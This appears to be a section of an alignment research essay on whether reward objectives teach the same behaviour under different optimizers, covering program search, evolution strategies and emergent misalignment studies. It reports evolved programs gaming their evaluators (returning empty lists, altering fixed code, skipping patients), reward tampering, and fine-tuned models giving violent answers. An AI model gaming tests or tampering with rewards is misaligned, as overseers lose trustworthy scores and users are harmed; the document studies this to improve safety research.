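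Both experiments replaced the trained reward model but still used gradient descent to train the neural networks that control REvolve's drivers and ICPL's jumpers. They show that a search over code can turn people's preferences into a usable reward, at least for simulated movement. They don't test whether such a reward could teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

### A scheduling program that exploits its evaluator

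A small example shows how a learned score can mislead a program search. Suppose a clinic that closes at 10:30 has one doctor and four patients, who all arrive at 9:00. Their appointments will take 60, 10, 20 and 30 minutes, in booking order. A reward model trained on managers' choices between pairs of past schedules has learned to subtract 0.04 for each minute of average waiting and 0.02 for each minute of overtime. The search proposes three programs.

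| Program | Average wait | Overtime | Patients seen | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: booking order | 55 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 | −2.80 |
| B: shortest appointment first | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 | −1.60 |
| C: like B, but skips anyone who would finish after closing | 13 minutes | 0 minutes | 3 | −0.53 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that managers would prefer B to A 77% of the time, which is reasonable. It also predicts that they would prefer C to B 74% of the time, although C sends a patient home untreated. The past schedules all included every patient, so the managers' choices contained no information about how bad it is to leave a patient out.

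C now becomes a parent. A later program might schedule only one patient, which would eliminate waiting and overtime and score 0, the highest possible. The clinic could prevent this by rejecting any schedule that omits a patient, or by asking the managers to compare some schedules that omit patients.

### Documented cases

Evolved programs exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers, including one about an evolutionary system that had to repair a faulty sorting program. The test checked only that no numbers in the output were out of order, and the "repaired" program passed by always returning an empty list. Lehman and colleagues conclude that such surprises are common in digital evolution. Because this kind of search used neither gradients nor neural networks, removing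 gradient descent doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

Recent cases are similar. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) used language models to evolve a program that spreads work evenly among a network's specialised parts, called experts. One version scored well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. A mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Reward hacking was a frequent problem in that study, even though a separate AI agent checked for known loopholes before each experiment began.

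*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes in detail two failures in a search for a rule that decides which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. First, two evolved rules kept everything. The evaluator had never checked how many items a rule kept, so the researchers added a check and repeated the test. Later, another program scored well by altering code that was supposed to stay fixed. OpenEvolve, the open-source system the researchers used, marks such code but doesn't prevent a diff from changing it.

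In all these cases the evaluator was an ordinary program, and someone could close the gap with a line or two of code. Gaps in a learned evaluator are harder to find and close. The best figures come from prompt search. In *PrefPO* (2026), Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari had a language model compare outputs and rewrite the losing prompt. The comparison used only the outputs, so favourable claims in a prompt couldn't help it win. A separate model then looked for prompts that gamed the criteria instead of meeting them. It still flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts, compared with 86% of those from TextGrad, a method that revises prompts using written criticism.

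Program search also lacks the averaging over nearby weights that may protect evolution strategies from narrow hacks. It keeps the exact program that scored well and builds on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population.

### Substitutes for the KL penalty

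The KL penalty in RLHF compares probabilities, but the clinic's programs don't assign any, because each produces a single schedule for a given list of patients. Developers usually limit how much the text can change instead. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could submit only a diff. A variant of PrefPO tells the model to make minimal changes. A developer could also subtract a penalty from the score for each changed line, or for length.

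Such penalties measure changes to the text, which may have little to do with changes in behaviour. Turning B into C takes only a line or two, so with a penalty of 0.1 per line, C would still score highest by a wide margin. Comparing the programs' decisions is closer to what KL divergence does, but it wouldn't help the clinic either. Going from A to B changes all four patients' starting times, while going from B to C affects only one patient. A limit on the number of changed decisions would therefore block the improvement before the hack.

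Prompts are easier to handle because a chatbot assigns each reply a probability under both the old prompt and the new one. A developer with access to those probabilities can estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions and include the usual penalty in the score.

Program search also lacks the limit of best-of-n, which can make a reply at most n times more likely. Suppose a hack needs three separate edits, and the language model proposes each with a probability of 1%. Writing all three at once would take about a million attempts on average. If each edit raises the score by itself, the search can keep each one and build on it, so it needs only about 300 attempts on average.

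### Reading the code before using it

One advantage of program search over any method that changes weights is that people can read the result. Anyone who opened program C would see the line that skips patients. Hazra and colleagues make the same argument for their reward functions, which are easier to check than a neural reward model. But the finished driver in their experiment is a network, so reading the reward function shows what training encouraged but not what the driver learned. A prompt has the same limitation, since the behaviour depends on the model it is given to.

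Reading the programs also takes time, since AlphaEvolve's often run to thousands of lines. Bäuerle and colleagues found that users mostly judged them by their scores, outputs and pictures of the results. The researchers who evolved memory rules found the oversized selections by checking which items the rules kept.

Another language model can do some of the checking for reward hacks. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent inspect each program after scoring and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. Work on ordinary coding agents provides some support for this approach. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, while extra hidden tests added little. A subtle hack could still get through, and a learned inspector used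 during the search is another evaluator that the search can exploit.

### The gradient-trained proposer

The search loop contains no derivatives, but gradient descent trained the language model that proposes the programs. Hazra and colleagues used GPT-4 because open models were considerably worse at writing rewards. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve and two similar systems report their results with leading commercial models. The proposer's training also affects which programs reach the evaluator. If safety training makes a model less likely to cheat, a search that uses it may produce fewer hacks, and a developer might wrongly credit the evaluator.

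Researchers disagree about how much the search adds to the proposer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking the model for many independent solutions and keeping the best can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit which found that none of 27 systems for recommendation and ranking had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

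*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) made a fair comparison on programs that manage mobile networks. Every method used the same model and 64 proposals per run, with ten runs each. Independent proposals brought little improvement after the first few, while evolution kept finding better programs. On most of their tasks, Yu and colleagues' method also beat the same number of reward functions written without feedback. The value of selection therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much the proposer already knows about it.

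Some systems also train the proposer during the search. *From Search to Signal* (2026) updates the proposer's parameters using each proposal's reward relative to the others in its group, as in GRPO. A developer who chose program search to avoid training a network would still be training one with such a system.

A researcher could test what depends on the proposer by keeping the evaluator and replacing the language model with random edits, as in older evolutionary systems. Such a search would probably find very little on a hard problem. After the search, the dependence matters less if the result is ordinary code like program B, which the clinic could run without a language model, than if it is an evolved prompt, which needs one to work.

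## Whether the same objective teaches the same behaviour under another optimizer

The clinic's reward model overrated the program that skips patients because no past schedule had left anyone out. Every training set has gaps like this, and a trained model still has to give some answer when a request falls into one. One argument holds that the answer depends on the optimizer as well as the objective:

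1. Many settings of a network's weights satisfy the same objective on the training data.
2. Some of these settings behave differently on other inputs.
3. The optimizer helps determine which setting a training run reaches.
4. A safety result obtained with one optimizer may therefore fail for a model trained on the same objective with another.

If this is right, alignment methods in general face the problem that evidence about them depends on the optimizer. Networks can fit the same training data and behave differently on other inputs. *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used gradient descent with a deliberately "poisoned" loss to find networks that fit 11 training examples and failed on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't normally find such networks, and researchers disagree about whether the optimizer is the reason.

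### One equation with two unknowns

A two-parameter model is enough to show how the optimizer can matter. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. The squared error is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the parameters add up to 2. The parameter settings (1, 1) and (3, −1) both fit the example perfectly, but on the input (1, −1) the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 4.

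Gradient descent from (0, 0) always reaches (1, 1). The loss has the same slope, 2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2), in both parameters, so they change by equal amounts and the difference between them stays fixed. With a learning rate of 0.1, they go to 0.4 each, then 0.64, and eventually 1. If training starts at (2, −2), where the difference is 4, the same rule leads to (3, −1).

An evolution strategy follows the same path on average. Adding independent noise of size σ to both parameters raises the average error by 2σ², whatever the parameters are, so the slope stays the same. But each update also contains random movement. Later updates correct movement that pushes the sum of the parameters away from 2, because it raises the error, but they don't correct changes in the difference between the parameters, which leave the error the same.

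After T steps with N altered copies, the random-walk formula gives the difference a variance of 2α²T/N. With a learning rate α of 0.1, 10 copies and 500 steps, the variance is 1. About a third of runs would predict more than 1 or less than −1 on the input (1, −1), while still predicting roughly 2 on the training input. Hoy and colleagues derive the same contrast for models of any size with a quadratic loss. In directions that don't affect the loss, gradient descent leaves the parameters at their starting values, while an evolution strategy keeps spreading them out.

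The data contain no information about the input (1, −1), so gradient descent's prediction of 0 is no more correct than 4, but it is more repeatable. A developer who tests one model trained by gradient descent from (0, 0) knows what the next one will do, whereas each new run of the evolution strategy needs its own test. Large networks trained by gradient descent also vary between runs, because their random initial weights and the order of their training examples differ, but the evolution strategy adds another source of variation.

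The developer could remove the ambiguity by changing the objective. Adding a second example, with input (1, −1) and answer 0, would make (1, 1) the only solution. A penalty on large parameters would also leave a single best setting. With a penalty of 0.1 × (θ₁² + θ₂²), that setting is about 0.95 for each parameter, and the penalty pulls back an evolution strategy that strays from it. Neither remedy is complete for a language model, because developers can't write an example for every unfamiliar request and a model with small weights isn't necessarily safe.

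In other models, an evolution strategy's noise adds random movement and also favours some solutions over others. Suppose the model predicts θ₁θ₂x₁ + θ₁x₂, and the only example has input (1, 0) and answer 1. Any parameters whose product is 1 fit the example. Gradient descent started at (2, 0.5) has no error and stays there. The evolution strategy's altered copies have squared errors averaging about 4.25σ² around that point, compared with 2σ² around (1, 1). It therefore tends to move towards (1, 1), where small changes to the parameters cause less error. As it does, its prediction for the input (0, 1) falls from 2 towards 1, even though it never trained on that input.

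### How much the architecture decides

These models are so simple that the optimizer and the starting point alone determine which solution training finds. In a neural network, the architecture may be the main influence. Many more settings of the weights may produce simple patterns than complicated ones, in which case almost any search would tend to find a simple pattern.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on many small networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones in 10,000 handwritten examples. They repeated the training a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples, and stopped each run once the network labeled every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's answers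 on 100 new images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

They compared these results with those from drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit all the training images. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide random networks. The same few tens of answer sets accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both procedures. SGD made errors on 1.88% of the new images on average, and random sampling on 1.61%.

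Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, with film reviews and photographs of clothing, and with several variants of SGD, including Adam. They conclude that the main reason networks generalise well is already present before training. But all their optimizers used gradients, so they didn't test an evolution strategy. The agreement also wasn't complete, because in 2.3% of the SGD runs the network gave a set of answers that never appeared among the million random samples. A difference of that size hardly affects average accuracy, but it could matter for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

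Chiang and colleagues report that, on small training sets, optimizers that use no gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. One of them, guess and check, draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the data. If a random network labels images as if by flipping coins, it will label 16 images from two classes correctly about once in 65,536 attempts, so the method is feasible at that size but not with 1,000 images. For 100 to 1,000 images, the team used local searches such as pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that reduce the loss. They also tested a deeper network with five images per class.

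Their explanation, the *volume hypothesis*, is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. Guess and check tests this directly because it samples the whole space, whereas the result of a local search also depends on where it started and which steps it took. In a talk about the work, Chiang and colleagues concede that the experiments with more images don't directly support the hypothesis.

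A recent proof makes the case for larger networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks weights at random from all those that fit the data to within a small tolerance. They show that this learner generalises if a much smaller network could explain the data. The larger network can reproduce the smaller one in an enormous number of ways, so these good solutions outnumber the bad ones. Let the small network have width w and depth d, the large one width W and depth D, and let n be the number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate is at most

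w × d × W × D / n

For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The number of examples needed therefore depends strongly on how simple the explanation is, and much less on the number of weights. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, where the error is at most roughly the network's width, W, times the fraction of labels that are wrong. For a network of width 1,000, this bound is useless once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

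Theoretical results for random guessing are mixed. In matrix factorization, a simple stand-in for a neural network, random guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider, and gradient descent provably generalises better. Making the network deeper improves random guessing.

For alignment, the main limitation of this work is that it tests networks on inputs like those they were trained on. Madhow and Wang's proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In the two-parameter example, suppose that distribution contains only (1, 1) and multiples of it, such as (2, 2). Then the parameter settings (1, 1) and (3, −1) both generalise perfectly, but they give different predictions for the input (1, −1). Guessing both parameters at random between −3 and 3, and keeping only pairs that add up to 2, could give any prediction from −4 to 4 for that input.

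The architecture could therefore explain why networks classify new digits correctly without explaining how a chatbot will behave in a language or situation its safety training didn't cover. A preference for simple patterns may well carry over to such cases, but the simplest pattern that fits a set of refusals isn't necessarily the one the developer wanted.

### Evidence that optimizers change the solution

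In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers pay too much attention to how fast optimizers train a network and too little to which solutions they reach. The architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer limits which of those functions training can reach. They also point out that gradient descent tends to find solutions near its starting point because it moves in small steps. A method that made large jumps might lose this bias, even on the same network.

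Their experiments compare three gradient methods, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Shampoo adjusts its steps for the way different weights' gradients vary together, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight separately. They used each optimizer to train a small network on three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, with the pixels shuffled differently in each version. All three optimizers started from identical weights, and they tuned each optimizer's settings separately. Averaged over ten runs, Shampoo kept the best accuracy across the three versions. Its networks also used fewer dimensions to represent the images.

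In another test, the network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still recognised some of the earlier digits. Reducing Adam's learning rate didn't help.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer designed to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, so small weights hardly move. In the two-parameter example, ordinary gradient descent starting at (0.2, 0.1) ends at (1.05, 0.95) and predicts 0.1 for the input (1, −1). If each gradient is multiplied by the square of its parameter, training from the same point with small steps ends near (1.82, 0.18) and predicts about 1.64. Random search can't explain this difference, because both optimizers use the exact gradient of the same loss.

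Pascanu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that rewriting the model can often achieve the same effect as changing the optimizer. Sparse training originally did this by replacing each weight with a power of another number. This is a good reason not to treat optimizers as uniquely powerful, but it doesn't help a developer who keeps the objective and replaces only the optimizer, without rewriting the model to compensate.

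These results are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues. Pascanu and colleagues measured what a network retained from earlier training after it was trained on something else, while Mingard and colleagues measured a network's outputs on more images of the kind it was trained on. Both used small networks, mostly on handwritten digits, and neither studied anything like a refusal.

In Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment with language models, the evolution strategy and GRPO used the same prompts and the same rewards for correct answers. By the end of the mathematics stage, before any chemistry training, chemistry accuracy had risen from 64% to 69% under the evolution strategy and fallen from 63% to 62% under GRPO. The cause may not be the optimizer itself, since the evolution strategy also received many more scored replies. Even so, the rewards alone did not determine how training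 affected chemistry accuracy.

### Emergent misalignment and training length

A model can learn more than its training examples contain. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first reported this in 2025 with GPT-4o.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, another copy on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the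 person down with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. The table lists every run of an open model that ended in misalignment.

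| Model | Run | Last step without detectable misalignment, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

In most of these runs, the model had nearly mastered the task before it became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment with little loss of task performance. For GPT-4o, where saving intermediate copies wasn't possible, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

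The pattern didn't hold for every kind of data. When the team fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No stopping point kept 90% of the task performance without misalignment. Giving bad medical advice is already close to what the alignment test measures, so a model may not be able to learn to give it without also scoring as misaligned.

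"Without detectable misalignment" is also a weaker claim than "safe". A test with 720 completions can miss a small change, and some of the early copies behaved badly under adversarial prompts. Under those prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

The results support the underdetermination argument even though the optimizer didn't change. The objective and data were also the same throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 could write insecure code almost as well at step 8 as at step 40. Yet one of the two copies would fantasise about violence, which can't be inferred from their performance on the task. If 32 more steps of the same optimizer can make this difference, a different optimizer might make one too.

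Schreiber and Goldstein trained all their models with gradients, so the stopping points may not apply to an evolution strategy. Long runs may be riskier with an evolution strategy. Plain gradient descent usually slows down once a model has learned the task, because the gradient of the loss shrinks, but an evolution strategy that normalizes its scores keeps taking steps of about the same length, even if the altered copies differ only slightly in quality.

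Random drift alone is unlikely to produce a specific kind of misbehaviour, and would more likely damage many abilities slightly. In Hoy and colleagues' first task, drift moved the model only about 0.0014 along any one direction chosen in advance, whereas GRPO's entire change had a length of 1. If emergent misalignment requires a targeted change of that size, drift would supply almost none of it. Misaligned models would instead have to score higher during training, perhaps because a generally malicious model also assigns a higher probability to insecure code.

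To test this, a researcher could train models with an evolution strategy, using the loss on the insecure code examples as the score, then do the same with the secure code and compare the models at equal task performance. With 30 altered copies, 128 examples per step and 100 steps, each run would need 384,000 forward passes. Gradient training needed one forward and one backward pass for each of the 5,400 examples. The experiment would be feasible on a small model, but small models rarely showed the effect when trained on code, so medical advice would be a better choice of training data because it affected all 12 models.

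### Reward and what a model pursues

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the common assumption that a model trained on a reward wants that reward is mistaken. His claim is usually quoted as "reward is not the optimization target". In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to care about clean floors or its owner's approval, or might simply acquire a habit, without wanting the reward itself.

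The argument draws on the policy-gradient formula, where the reward is only a multiplier that determines how much more likely a reply becomes. The model doesn't need to represent the reward. Turner also argues that an agent may never learn to tamper with its reward, because tampering can't be reinforced if the agent never tries it during training. An agent that already cares about clean floors might avoid tampering because it could foresee that the resulting rewards would change what it cares about.

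Part of this argument holds for any optimizer, because being selected for a high score is different from wanting one. An evolution strategy multiplies the reward by the noise it adds to the weights instead of by ∇log π, but the finished model still doesn't need to represent the reward. Natural selection doesn't use policy gradients either, and it selected people for reproducing, yet many people use contraception.

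Turner's claim that reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action fits policy gradients better than evolution strategies. When a chatbot is rewarded for a good reply, a policy-gradient step changes the weights to make that reply more likely. An evolution strategy that tests 30 randomly altered copies of the model also reinforces many random changes that had nothing to do with the reply. Turner's claim therefore describes an evolution strategy's average update better than any single update.

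His point about tampering depends most on how the optimizer explores. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with its reward on any attempt. In a million attempts sampled from that model, the chance that it tampers even once is about 0.1%, so a policy gradient would probably never reinforce tampering. An evolution strategy runs altered copies of the model, and one of them might tamper far more often than the original, though this is still unlikely if the noise is small. A program search makes much larger changes, as when an evolved program altered code that was supposed to stay fixed. We have less reason to expect such a search to overlook a high-scoring hack just because earlier candidates never tried it.

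Turner's argument also doesn't apply to an agent that chooses its actions by predicting how much reward each one will bring. Such an agent pursues reward, or at least its own prediction of it, because its developers designed it to make decisions that way. Replacing its optimizer would change how accurately it predicts reward, but it would still pursue the reward it predicts.

Turner distinguishes an objective from what a model learns from it. Developers who train with gradient descent can't infer a model's goals from its reward function. They have the same problem with a new optimizer, and the habits they have observed in gradient-trained models become a less reliable guide to what a model will learn.

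### Repeating alignment research on other systems

If results may not carry over, researchers can repeat the experiments. Much alignment research could be repeated even on AI systems that differ from today's language models in far more than their last stage of training. Tests for dangerous capabilities, deception or sabotage need only a system that takes inputs and produces outputs. Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 sentences would work unchanged on a model trained by an evolution strategy.

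Researchers could also repeat many training experiments on any system that they can train to do specific things. For example, they have given models hidden goals and asked other teams to find them, and have let models cheat in training to see whether they then behave badly elsewhere. Even if the results changed, researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the comparison.

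Interpretability research may partly carry over to models trained with a different optimizer. One common method is to break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and work out what each one represents. This method doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If different systems learn similar concepts because they learn about the same world, researchers might also be able to translate one system's internal representations into another's. The case is stronger for a language model that was only fine-tuned with an evolution strategy, because its architecture and nearly all its knowledge come from ordinary pretraining.

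Some alignment methods rely on features that other systems lack. For example, monitoring written reasoning requires a system that writes out its reasoning, and program search may produce a scheduling rule that doesn't.

The harder problem is that a test can run without errors but no longer measure what it was meant to. A questionnaire might reliably identify language models that flatter their users, yet predict nothing about a system that generalises differently. Artificial examples of misalignment could also become less realistic if the bad behaviour researchers train into the new system differs from what would arise there on its own.

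Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a single test can easily mislead, even among gradient-trained models. They measured both truthfulness and alignment, and in the code experiments only 5 of the 15 affected runs got worse on both. Suppose a developer found that alignment scores predicted truthfulness in one set of models and kept only the alignment test. With a new optimizer, the alignment score might stay the same while truthfulness fell. Repeating an old experiment therefore has to include checking that the test still predicts the behaviour it stands for. For a refusal test, this means trying real attacks on the new model, and for a honeypot test, watching what the model does when given real tools.
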